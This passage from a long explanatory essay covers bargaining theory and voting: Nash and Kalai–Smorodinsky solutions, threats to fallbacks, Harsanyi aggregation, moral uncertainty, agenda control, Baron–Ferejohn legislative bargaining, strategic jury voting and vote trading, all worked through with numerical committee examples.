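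The rules also differ in how they treat allies. Treutlein considers three people who must divide a surplus between two uses. One use benefits the first two people equally, and the other benefits only the third. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half the surplus to each use. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the use that benefits two people, because their gain appears twice in the product of gains that it maximizes. Treutlein counts this in favour of the Nash solution. But it also means a delegation could increase its share by sending two negotiators with separate vetoes instead of one.

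### Side payments and the fallback

In the committee of three, plan W had the largest total but hurt A and B, plan M hurt C, and only plan K benefited everyone. Suppose now that the members must all agree, can pay one another, and each care only about money, valuing every dollar equally. They then choose W, because it leaves the most to divide, and all three rules split the surplus over the fallback equally.

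| If talks fail | Fallback payoffs (A, B, C) | Surplus from W | Final payoffs (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | (0, 0, 0) | 12 | (4, 4, 4) |
| K passes | (2, 2, 3) | 5 | (3.67, 3.67, 4.67) |
| M passes | (5, 4, −6) | 9 | (8, 7, −3) |
| W passes | (−2, −1, 15) | 0 | (−2, −1, 15) |

If failure means nothing happens, C pays 6 to A and 5 to B. If failure means M passes, C pays 10 to A and 8 to B. This is 3 more than the 15 it gets from W, but C accepts because it would lose 6 if M passed. The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument in 1960 that when people can bargain freely and at no cost, they reach the efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start, and the rights determine only who pays whom.

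This result depends on unanimity. Garrido-Merchán gives the simplest example of majority rule, in which any two of three members can take a dollar and divide it. For no pair to want to break away, each pair's shares must add up to at least $1. Together, these three requirements mean the members would need $1.50 in total, but they have only $1.

The committee has the same difficulty. A and B can pass M and share 9. A and C can pass W and share 13, leaving B with a loss of 1, while B and C can pass W and share 14. Satisfying every pair would take 18 in total, but W provides only 12, so the core is empty. M was stable under majority rule without side payments, but once they are allowed, C can bribe A to abandon M, B can then make A or C a better offer, and no division is stable.

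Members may also try to make the fallback worse for others. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor imagines a bargainer who gains access to an action that costs them nothing but that the other person would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid. If both expect to split the surplus over the fallback, the threat is worth 500 dollars, even though nobody carries it out. In the committee, suppose A finds a way to lower C's payoff by 6 if talks fail. The fallback becomes (0, 0, −6) and the final payoffs become (6, 6, 0), so B gains as much from A's threat as A does.

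Diffractor suggests counting only fallbacks in which each side does what is best for itself given what the other does. A would then have no reason to hurt C after talks had failed, so C could ignore the threat. But there may be many such fallbacks, and Diffractor has no convincing way to choose among them. Predicting the division therefore requires predicting what would happen if talks broke down, which outsiders seldom observe when talks succeed.

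### When a compromise looks like one agent's choice

If the members can't make side payments and get nothing without an agreement, K is the only plan that all three accept, and the product of their gains is 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. Strictly, the formula applies to a convex set of possible payoffs, which the members can create by allowing lotteries between plans. The lottery with the highest product of expected gains gives K a probability of about 97.6 per cent and W about 2.4 per cent, which raises the product to 12.07. A real committee would probably settle for K because the improvement is so small.

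An outsider could explain the choice of K without mentioning bargaining. Suppose a single decision-maker gives A's and B's payoffs a weight of 1 and C's payoff a weight of w. The weighted totals are:

- W: 15w − 3
- M: 9 − 6w
- K: 4 + 3w

K has a higher total than M if w is above about 0.556, and a higher total than W if w is below about 0.583. A decision-maker with a weight of 0.57 would therefore choose K.

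More generally, when the feasible set is convex, every Pareto-optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a stronger result about a group's preferences as a whole. His theorem assumes that each member's preferences and the group's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. It also assumes, in Treutlein's formulation, that if every member considers one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. Under these assumptions, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with no negative weights.

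In outline, if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too, so the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. An even chance of two outcomes gives each member the average of their utilities for those outcomes, and it must do the same for the group. At other odds, the averages are weighted by the probabilities. A function that always preserves averages like this is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

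Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the weights. The theorem also breaks down when members disagree about the probabilities. Peitler and Schlag propose to set the weights by giving each person's worst available option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adding up everyone's utilities. In the committee, this method gives M 2.0, K 1.6, W 1.0 and the fallback about 0.8, so it selects M, under which C loses 6.

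A planner with the power to impose a decision might accept that result, but C would not agree to it in a negotiation. Treutlein makes this objection to a similar method, which sets the weights by how widely each person's utilities vary. Treutlein prefers to choose the compromise first and work out the weights afterwards.

The weights in a negotiation therefore result from bargaining and change when the bargaining position changes. Without side payments, the fallback stays in place whether it is M or W. C's implied weight is below 0.556 if the fallback is M and above 0.583 if it is W. The members' preferences are identical in all these cases. An analyst could use weights estimated from one negotiation to predict other choices made under the same agreement, but not the result of a new negotiation with a different fallback.

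Peitler and Schlag make the more general point that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution amounts to choosing the best option according to a single social preference that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

### Should a coalition maximise expected utility?

Some researchers take this as a reason to doubt that a rational group must be a unified agent. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both value each extra slice of cake as much as the last, merging into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has the larger weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent to how the cake is divided, and a tiny incentive could lead it to give all the cake to one of them. No choice of weights makes the agent prefer a fair division.

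The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who works on AI alignment, argues that a group may reasonably reject independence, one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Independence requires that an agent that prefers x to y also prefer a given chance of x to the same chance of y, whatever happens otherwise. In his example, a married couple must choose a city. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like best. The following utilities, measured from a fallback of zero, fit this example.

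| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If only Atlanta and Boston are possible, the Nash solution is Boston. When California is also possible, the couple must decide in advance where to go if the offer does not come. With Boston as the second choice, the expected utilities are 2.0 for Alice and 8.8 for Bob, and their product is 17.6. With Atlanta, they are 2.2 and 8.2, and the product is 18.04. The couple should plan on Atlanta because it gives the higher product, which reflects that Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants. This violates independence, since a possible move to California reverses their preference between the other two cities.

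Suppose a couple has chosen Atlanta, the offer falls through, and somebody then lets them switch to Boston for a penny. If they paid, an outsider could make money from them. Garrabrant replies that they will refuse, because they are keeping to an agreement that was fair when they made it.

Critics answer that people who merge their interests should at least reach the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no one can do better without someone else doing worse. Every point on that frontier maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, so a well-designed merger produces an expected-utility maximiser. Sometimes several outcomes tie for the highest weighted sum, and the parties may then need a lottery to choose between them. Wentworth and Lorell reached a similar conclusion about the two men who shared a pizza.

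The critics also have an answer to the cake example. Suppose it sometimes takes fewer resources to provide a slice to Alice and sometimes fewer to provide it to Bob. An agent that weights them equally would give each slice to whichever of them takes fewer resources to serve. If that is each of them about half the time, both would expect more cake than if they always shared equally.

For this couple, a weighted sum ranks Atlanta above Boston if Alice's weight is more than three times Bob's. The Nash solution implies weights in inverse proportion to the members' gains. When California is a possibility, Alice's weight is about 3.7 times Bob's, and the couple can be described as a unified agent that prefers California, then Atlanta, then Boston. Without California, her weight is only twice his, and the agent prefers Boston. The critics are therefore right about any single agreement that covers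 every contingency, but Garrabrant is right that a couple who negotiate this way will not show the same preferences from one agreement to the next.

Ngo also objects that real parties often cannot write a complete agreement. They cannot foresee every choice, they have reason to exaggerate how much they want something, and whoever loses a coin toss has reason to back out. They may also refuse to hand full control to one decision-maker, even one who promises to take everyone's interests into account. Ngo therefore expects coalitions to agree on procedures, such as having one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece, instead of a utility function. He compares this to countries that accept the inefficiency of democratic competition because they do not trust a dictator. The argument is plausible as a description of human institutions, but Ngo presents it as an early sketch and has not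 yet shown which procedures rational parties would choose.

### Bargaining among moral theories

One person can face a similar problem without any risk of lies or broken promises. Someone unsure whether animals matter as much as people may want to give weight to several moral theories at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat each theory as a party to a negotiation. They use a version of the Nash formula that raises the gain according to each theory to the power of the person's credence in it, which is the probability they give to the theory being true.

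The main rival to the bargaining approach is maximising expected choiceworthiness. An act's expected choiceworthiness is the sum of its values according to each theory, weighted by the credence in that theory. This method treats theories much as Harsanyi's theorem treats members of a group, and it works only if the theories' values share a common scale. The bargaining approach needs no such scale, but it does need a fallback, and there is no obvious one because moral theories do not literally negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including doing nothing, the worst available result according to each theory, and a lottery that selects which theory to follow, with each theory's chance equal to the credence in it.

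They illustrate one difficulty with Jenny, who must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving money to reduce the risk of human extinction and giving it to help homeless people. She has equal credence in two theories. The first slightly favours killing one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. The second slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing one. The table shows the value of each combination of choices under the first theory and then the second.

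| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats this as one decision, the Nash solution is to let two die and fund the work on extinction, which has a value of 9 under each theory. If she takes the two choices separately, the solution is to toss a coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 under both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious flaw, because nobody can treat all of life's choices as one decision, and any smaller grouping is arbitrary. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer either way, provided that, under each theory, the value of one choice doesn't depend on the other. Committee members who care about different issues can lose in the same way by settling each issue independently.

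Their other main objection concerns a donor torn between fighting poverty and protecting animals. Many people in this position want to split the money. If each theory values each extra dollar as much as the last, maximising expected choiceworthiness gives everything to one cause unless the two are exactly tied. The bargaining approach recommends a split, but rates a lottery for the whole sum, with suitable odds, equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the lottery, so the formula does not capture their reason for splitting.

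The bargaining approach does better than maximising expected choiceworthiness when an unlikely theory implies that an enormous amount is at stake. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness might have to devote their life to helping insects despite being almost certain that insects feel nothing. Under the bargaining approach, if there are two options and the fallback is the worst result according to each theory, a theory with a credence of 1 per cent determines the choice only 1 per cent of the time, however high the stakes are according to that theory. Other fallbacks give such a theory more influence, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not sure that this influence would be a mistake. They tentatively conclude that maximising expected choiceworthiness is better overall.

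The problem of separate choices seems the stronger of their two main objections, because making the choices separately can leave Jenny with a result that both theories consider much worse than one she could have had. A committee can avoid this by negotiating over several issues together, but its members must then know how much the others care about each issue.

### Why members miss deals that would benefit them all

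So far we have assumed that members know one another's payoffs and keep their promises. If either assumption fails, they may not reach the Pareto frontier.

Suppose the committee allows side payments, the fallback is nothing, and only A and B know what W would cost them. The members report their payoffs, choose the plan with the largest reported total and split the reported surplus equally. If everyone is honest, each gets 4. If A claims that W would cost it 5 instead of 2, the reported total falls from 12 to 9. The committee still chooses W, and A's true payoff rises to 6, while B and C get 3 each. But B has the same incentive. If B also exaggerates its cost by 3, the reported total for W is only 6, which is less than the 7 that K provides. The committee then chooses K and each member gets 2.33, so A and B are both worse off than if everyone had been honest.

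In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied sales in which the buyer and seller each know only what the object is worth to themselves. Either may walk away, nobody outside the deal adds money, and the possible valuations overlap, so neither person can be sure a sale is worthwhile. They proved that under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee that a sale happens exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

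Suppose the buyer pays the value the seller reports, while the seller receives the value the buyer reports. Neither can improve their own price by lying, so neither has a reason to lie. But if the object is worth 40 to the seller and 70 to the buyer, the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives 70. Somebody else has to provide the missing 30, which is the entire gain from the sale.

Without that subsidy, private information inevitably prevents some good deals, but the loss can be modest. If both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's valuation is at least 25 higher than the seller's. About 28 per cent of pairs then trade, although 50 per cent would gain from trading. The missed sales are the least valuable ones, so the pairs still achieve 84 per cent of the possible gains.

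Enforcement can be a problem even when everyone knows all the payoffs. Coase's argument suggests that groups competing for power should agree on efficient policies and then compensate the losers, an idea called the "political Coase theorem". Daron Acemoglu argued in 2003 that this often fails because nobody can enforce a contract against those who control the state. A ruler may promise low taxes to encourage investment, but once people have invested, the ruler can gain by taxing them heavily. Citizens might offer to pay the ruler to give up power, but after the ruler has left, they have little reason to keep paying. Both sides can foresee this, so they may keep policies they know are wasteful.

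In the committee, W requires C to pay A and B, but C's gain may arrive only after the vote. If C can then refuse to pay, A and B could be left with losses of 2 and 1, so they will not vote for W in return for a promise. To make W as good as K for them, C would have to pay at least 4 to A and 3 to B at the time of the vote. If C cannot raise that money, the committee passes K and gives up 5 that all three members know they could have had.

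## What theory predicts when members control the agenda, vote strategically or trade votes

In a committee, somebody usually makes a proposal, the others vote on it, and a rule settles what happens if it fails. Few committees vote on every pair of options or negotiate until everyone agrees. Models that include the proposal, the vote and the fallback can often predict an outcome even when the core is empty, but the prediction depends on who may propose, what the fallback is and how far ahead the members look.

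### One proposal against the fallback

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied local referendums in which an agenda setter, either a school board or a public agency, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject.

Suppose the options lie on a line and each member prefers options closer to their own ideal point. The median member's ideal is 3, the setter's is 4, and the fallback is 2.5. Each member votes for whichever is closer, the proposal or the fallback, so the point halfway between the two separates the yes votes from the no votes. A proposal x above the fallback passes if that halfway point is no higher than the median's ideal:

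(2.5 + x) / 2 ≤ 3

The highest x that passes is therefore 3.5. The setter would like 4, but 4 would fail, so the setter proposes 3.5. This passes because the median member is as far from the proposal as from the fallback, and the model assumes that indifferent members vote yes.

For any fallback q below 3, the limit is 6 − q, so a fallback that is worse for the median member gives the setter a higher limit.

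| Fallback | What the median member accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | Only 3 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 4 |

As with the committee of three under unanimity, the fallback changes the result even though the options stay the same.

The setter has an advantage because no one else can make proposals. If any member could, someone would propose 3, which would beat every other option by Black's theorem. *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2020) models the intermediate cases, in which the median member sometimes gets to make a counter-proposal. Romer and Rosenthal's model is the special case in which that never happens.

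Romer and Rosenthal's own setter has no ideal point and wants the largest budget that will pass. If the median voter's ideal is 3, this budget is 4 when the fallback is 2, and 6 when the fallback is zero. Voters whose ideals are 2, 3 and 4 would all prefer a budget of 4 to one of 6. They are therefore better off if the agency can spend 2 without asking them than if it needs their approval for every dollar, because in the second case it can threaten them with no service. Romer and Rosenthal thought that "zero-base budgeting", a reform then before the US Congress that would have made programmes justify their budgets from nothing, might increase spending for the same reason.

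Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for a new one. A cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the condition of the old one, provided that replacement is worthwhile at all. Some voters tolerate overspending better than others, so the voter the department must satisfy is not always the one with the median ideal. Each of the three voters in the example is decisive for some condition of the old bridge. To test the model, Romer and Rosenthal suggested comparing school districts in Oregon, where the fallback budget depended on what a district had spent in 1916.

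### Proposals that the voters cannot judge

These voters know what a proposal would do for them. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) examines what happens when voters may not know this. In its example, a proposer knows of several workable policies and offers one to a responder, who can approve it or keep the fallback, worth 0 to both. A policy is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, where x is random, never negative and 1 on average. A policy picked at random is therefore worth 1 on average to each side, more than the fallback. In the example, 86 per cent of policies benefit both.

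If the responder can never judge a policy, the proposer offers the one with the highest x. The highest x among K policies averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 1.83 for three policies and 2.08 for four. The responder should therefore approve when the proposer has three policies to choose from and refuse when there are four.

Now suppose there are eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder can judge the proposal. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, responders who cannot judge the proposal approve it about 17 per cent of the time. If they always approved, the proposer would choose policies that harm them so often that they would do better to refuse. If they always refused, only responders who could judge the policy would approve it, so the proposer would offer a mutually beneficial policy whenever there was one, and those who could not judge it would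 do better to approve. In this equilibrium, the proposer offers a mutually beneficial policy in about 84 per cent of cases, yet only 34 per cent of proposals pass.

Both sides would do better if the proposer drew a policy at random instead of choosing one. The proposer's expected payoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.90 and the responder's from 0.10 to 1.03. Ali and colleagues see the same suspicion of a proposer's choice in the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, when senators wondered why President Wilson had brought home this particular text. This illustrates the model but does not test it, because the senators had many other objections.

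### Dividing a fixed sum

Under majority rule alone, no division of money is stable. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, obtained a prediction by specifying the procedure. In each round, one of n members, chosen at random with equal probability, proposes a division, where n is odd. Under a closed rule, the members vote on the proposal at once, without amendments. If a majority accepts it, the game ends. If not, a new round begins and the money is worth d times as much to everyone, where the discount factor d lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when members are more patient.

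The solution takes four steps:

- Before chance picks a proposer, all members are in the same position. If they will agree at once on how to divide one unit, each expects 1/n.
- A member who votes a proposal down expects the same 1/n, but a round later, so it is worth d/n now.
- Each member therefore accepts any proposal that gives them at least d/n.
- The proposer needs a majority, which means (n − 1)/2 votes besides their own. They pay d/n for each of those votes and give everyone else nothing.

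The proposer keeps 1 − d(n − 1)/(2n). Since this proposal passes, the members do agree at once, as the first step assumed.

If three fully patient members are dividing 12 points, each can expect 4 from another round. The proposer therefore gives 4 to one partner and keeps 8, and the third member gets 0. If members value the next round at half as much (d = 0.5), a partner accepts 2 and the split is 10, 2, 0. In a legislature of 51 patient members, the proposer keeps 51 per cent, 25 partners get 2 per cent each and the other 25 members get nothing. The proposer's share never falls below half, however large the legislature. If the decision had to be unanimous, the three patient members would get 4 each, because the proposer would have to give 4 to both of the others.

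A higher chance of proposing can reduce a member's expected share, as explained in the course notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016). Suppose A, B and C have two rounds to divide 12 points, are patient, and get nothing if both proposals fail. A proposes with probability 0.4, and B and C with probability 0.3 each. Whoever proposes in the last round can keep all 12 points, so if the first proposal fails, A expects 4.8 and the others 3.6 each. B and C therefore never choose A as a partner in the first round, because each can win the other's vote with fewer points. Before the first draw, A expects 3.36 points, and B and C expect 4.32 each.

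If members know the order of proposers in advance, the first proposer may take everything. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol propose in turn and receive fixed fallback payoffs if all three proposals fail. Suppose those payoffs are 2, 3 and 6 out of 12 points, with no discounting.

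In the last round, Carol offers Alice 2 points for her vote, keeps 10 and leaves Bob nothing. Alice will therefore accept 2 from Bob in the round before, which lets him keep 10 and leave Carol nothing. So in the first round Carol gains nothing by refusing, and Alice can keep all 12 points with Carol's vote. Carol has the best fallback payoff and makes the last proposal, but Alice can win her vote with fewer points than Bob's. In the laboratory, people rarely reason this far ahead, and Agranov and colleagues found that longer games led to more equal offers.

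The 8–4–0 split also depends on Baron and Ferejohn's restriction to stationary equilibria, in which members behave the same way in the same situation whatever happened in earlier rounds. Without that restriction, according to the same course notes, any division can be an equilibrium if there are at least five members and d is high enough (above 0.875 for five members). For example, the members might all expect equal shares. If a proposer asks for more, a majority votes no, and the next proposer gives the previous one nothing. Such equilibria require everyone to remember who did what, which is difficult in a legislature whose membership changes.

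With the restriction, each member's expected payoff is unique if every coalition has the same sum to divide, even when some members are more patient or more likely to propose. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (Evdokimov 2026) shows that payoffs may not be unique when the sum depends on who joins the coalition, as when a government's success depends on its ministers' skills. In one example, a member who would reduce the sum sometimes passes up the chance to propose. The more often she passes, the more the other members expect to get later and the larger the share they demand for their votes now. This gives her a further reason to pass, so the same committee can settle into more than one pattern of behavior.

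### What amendments change

Many legislatures use an open rule, which allows amendments before the vote. *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) analyses a version in which, after each proposal, a randomly chosen second member either endorses it, which sends it to a vote, or replaces it with their own. To prevent an amendment, the proposer must offer a member more than is needed to win their vote. The offer must match what that member could expect from taking over as proposer.

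For three patient members dividing 12 points, the proposer now keeps about 6.9, gives one member 5.1 and gives the third nothing. Half the time, the third member is randomly picked and replaces the proposal, so agreement takes one extra round on average.

In a larger legislature, satisfying everyone who might propose an amendment costs too much. The table shows Britz and Gersbach's results for 51 members.

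| Discount factor | Rule | Proposer keeps | Paid enough to endorse | Paid only enough to vote yes | Average extra rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Closed | 51% | – | 25 members, 2.0% each | 0 |
| Near 1 | Open | 27% | 7 members, 5.4% each | 18 members, 2.0% each | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | Closed | 76% | – | 25 members, 1.0% each | 0 |
| 0.5 | Open | 47% | 10 members, 4.8% each | 15 members, 0.3% each | 4 |

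The open rule divides the money more equally, and very patient members lose almost nothing from delay. With a discount factor of 0.5, however, delay destroys two thirds of the value on average, and all 51 members would be better off if nobody could propose amendments. Under the open rule, the first proposer's expected payoff is 9.6 per cent of the original sum, compared with 75.5 per cent without amendments. Each other member's is 0.47 per cent, compared with 0.49 per cent.

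Baron and Ferejohn predicted an average delay of only one round for patient members. Britz and Gersbach get longer delays because they allow for members who would amend a proposal given the chance but will vote for it once somebody else has endorsed it. Their results cover one fairly simple family of strategies and do not rule out other equilibria. Britz and Gersbach suggest that a large legislature could let a small, representative committee bargain under an open rule and then vote on the committee's proposal under a closed one.

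### Looking ahead to the next vote

Members can also look ahead when they choose among fixed options. In the earlier cycle, A ranks the plans X, Y, Z; B ranks them Y, Z, X; and C ranks them Z, X, Y. The committee votes first between X and Y, and the winner then faces Z.

If everyone votes sincerely, the result is again Z, which A likes least.

Members who look ahead start from the last vote, where they have no reason to misstate their preferences. X would lose to Z in that vote, but Y would beat Z because A and B both prefer Y. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between Z and Y. A votes for Y instead of X, B also votes for Y, and Y wins both votes. By voting against their favourite, A gets their second choice, worth $2,000, instead of their third, worth $1,000. Miller, Grofman and Feld credit the standard framework for analysing such votes to Robin Farquharson's 1969 book in *Cycle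 avoiding trajectories*.

Strategic voting changes the result under every agenda.

| First vote | Winner faces | Result if members vote sincerely | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | Z | Z | Y |
| Y against Z | X | X | Z |
| X against Z | Y | Y | X |

The agenda setter can still get any of the three plans, but needs to know how the members will vote. To get Z, the setter should put Z last if members vote sincerely and X last if they look ahead. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concluded that controlling the agenda is sometimes enough to control a group's decision.

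If there is a Condorcet winner and the committee votes on the options in pairs like this, the setter loses this power, because the Condorcet winner wins under any agenda, whether or not members look ahead. English-speaking and Scandinavian legislatures mostly vote this way, which is called the amendment procedure. Most parliaments in continental Europe instead use the successive procedure, in which they vote on the options one at a time and stop at the first that gets a majority.

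The successive procedure can reject a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, but strategic voting can prevent this. In the earlier example of the three bears, warm porridge is the Condorcet winner. Suppose they vote on it first, and each bear votes yes only to its favourite among the remaining options. Papa bear wants hot and Mama bear wants cold, so warm fails. Baby bear prefers hot to cold, so hot wins the final vote. If Mama bear looks ahead, she sees that rejecting warm porridge will give her hot, which she likes least, so she votes for warm and it passes.

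*On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) cites the more general result that any option an agenda setter can make win under the amendment procedure can also win under the successive procedure with some agenda. The reverse is false, since hot porridge can win under the successive procedure with some agenda but cannot win under the amendment procedure with any.

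### Why no voting rule guarantees honesty

Members still have an incentive to vote strategically when they vote on all the options at once instead of in sequence. In A.D. 105, Pliny the Younger described a Roman Senate debate about whether to acquit, banish or execute the freedmen of a consul who had died mysteriously. Pliny favoured acquittal, which had more supporters than either alternative, and persuaded the Senate to vote on all three options at once. The leader of the senators who favoured execution then gave up his proposal and joined the supporters of banishment.

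Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that, under four conditions, every voting rule has some set of rankings for which a member gets a result they prefer by misreporting their own. The conditions are that at least three options can win, members may hold any ranking, the rule always picks one winner from the reported rankings, and no member is a dictator whose favourite always wins. The theorem covers any rule that meets these conditions, including one that an AI system might apply to feedback from several people.

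The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply when there are only two options, and majority voting then gives nobody a reason to lie. Nor does it apply when preferences are single-peaked along a known line, where a committee can ask for everyone's ideal point and choose the median. Drawing one ballot at random and following it also gives nobody a reason to lie, though it leaves the decision to chance.

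The theorem also doesn't show how often or how easily members can manipulate a vote. In the vote on X, Y and Z, A had to know how B and C ranked the plans. In 2020 the economists Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill defined an obvious manipulation as one that a voter can recognise without such knowledge. A dishonest vote is an obvious manipulation if its worst possible result is better than the worst possible result of an honest vote, or if its best possible result is better than the best possible result of an honest vote. Many familiar rules allow manipulation but no obvious manipulation, mainly because one vote seldom changes much.

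Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) extend the idea to groups whose members coordinate their votes in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*. Suppose the committee holds a single vote on X, Y and Z, and Y wins if there is a three-way tie. If A votes for X and C for Z, any plan could win, depending on B's vote. If A and C both vote for X, X is certain to win. Both prefer X to Y, so they can cooperate to rule out Y without knowing anything about B.

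Under any voting rule that always elects an option with a majority of first choices, some group of voters provably has an obvious manipulation if there are at least three voters and three options. The only possible exception is four voters choosing among three options, where the Borda count, for example, gives no group an obvious manipulation. Under these rules, a group smaller than half the electorate never has an obvious manipulation. When the number of voters is odd, the smallest group that has one is a bare majority.

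Among rules that consider only first choices, only dictatorship gives complete protection, but others come close. For example, one member might decide unless all the others agree on something else. At least all but one of the members would then have to cooperate for an obvious manipulation. An analyst therefore needs to know whether a majority can coordinate its votes, because if it can, even a perfect record of each member's honest ranking may not be enough to predict the result.

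### Voting against one's own evidence

Group members who want the same thing can still vote strategically if they have different information, as Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued about juries in 1998.

Suppose 12 jurors think a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each then gets a private impression of the evidence, and each impression has an 80 per cent chance of being right. They all want to convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 90 per cent, and a conviction must be unanimous.

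A juror whose impression is that the defendant is innocent can change the verdict only if the other 11 all vote to convict, since otherwise the defendant goes free. If the others are voting honestly, 11 impressions then point to guilt and one to innocence. Each impression multiplies or divides the odds of guilt by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, and the juror should vote to convict.

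The same reasoning applies to every juror, but if they all voted to convict whatever they thought, their votes would contain no information. A juror with doubts should then trust their own impression and acquit. The equilibrium lies in between. Jurors who think the defendant is guilty vote to convict, and those who think the defendant is innocent do so with a probability s that leaves them indifferent. A juror votes to convict with probability 0.8 + 0.2s if the defendant is guilty and 0.2 + 0.8s if not. When the other 11 have voted to convict, a juror with the opposite impression must put the odds of guilt at exactly 9 to 1:

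(0.2/0.8) × [(0.8 + 0.2s) / (0.2 + 0.8s)]¹¹ = 9

The solution is s = 0.58, so these jurors vote against their own evidence more than half the time.

| Rule | How jurors vote | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 must agree | Honestly | 0.0000004% | 93% |
| All 12 must agree | Strategically | 0.7% | 65% |
| 7 of 12 are enough | Honestly | 0.4% | 2% |

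When seven votes are enough to convict, honest voting is an equilibrium. A juror's vote then matters only when the other 11 are split six to five in favour of conviction. In that case, the juror's own impression of guilt raises the probability of guilt to 94 per cent, and an impression of innocence lowers it to 50 per cent. The seven-vote rule makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than unanimity, although people usually defend unanimity as a protection for the innocent. Enlarging the jury does not eliminate the errors under unanimity, whose rates approach 0.8 per cent and 70 per cent as the number of jurors grows. Under majority rule, both rates approach zero.

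The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that these jurors never talk to one another. In 2000 Peter Coughlan pointed out that jurors who share a standard of proof can hold a straw poll before voting. They have an incentive to answer it honestly, and can then all vote for the verdict that the combined evidence supports. The problem returns when some jurors would convict on weaker evidence than others, because jurors may then misstate their views in the poll.

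### Trading votes

Members who want different things can also gain by trading votes. Suppose A wants a road and B wants a bridge. Each sponsor gains 5 from their own project and loses 2 from the other's. C loses 2 from each project in the low-loss case and 4 from each in the high-loss case.

| Result | A | B | C (low cost) | Total (low cost) | C (high cost) | Total (high cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
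| Road only | 5 | −2 | −2 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| Bridge only | −2 | 5 | −2 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | −8 | −2 |

If members vote sincerely, each project fails by two votes to one. If A and B agree to support each other's project, both pass, and A and B gain 3 each. When C's cost is low, the trade raises the committee's total by 2. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended vote trading in 1962 partly because it lets members who care strongly about one measure outweigh those who care little. When C's cost is high, the trade lowers the total by 2. A and B make the same deal in both cases, because C's losses don't affect them.

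C can try to break up the deal by offering to vote for the road if A votes against the bridge. A would then get 5 instead of 3, and C would lose half as much. But B and C both prefer no projects to the road alone, so they could agree to cancel it, and then A and B could start again. The three packages form a majority cycle. Peter Bernholz showed in 1973 that two members can profit from such a trade only if there is a cycle, provided each member's view of one project doesn't depend on whether the other passes.

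Vote trading also depends on members keeping their promises. If the committee votes on the road first, A has no immediate reason to support the bridge afterwards. Legislators can put both projects into a single bill, or trust each other to keep promises because a colleague who breaks one will find it hard to make another deal.

William Riker and Steven Brams described a worse possibility in 1973, which they called the paradox of vote trading. The following example has the same structure as theirs but different numbers. Suppose each pair of members sponsors two of six projects, with the same payoffs as the road and the bridge when the cost to the third member is high. Each pair makes the same kind of trade.

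| Trade | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 3 | −8 |
| A and C | 3 | −8 | 3 |
| B and C | −8 | 3 | 3 |
| All three trades | −2 | −2 | −2 |

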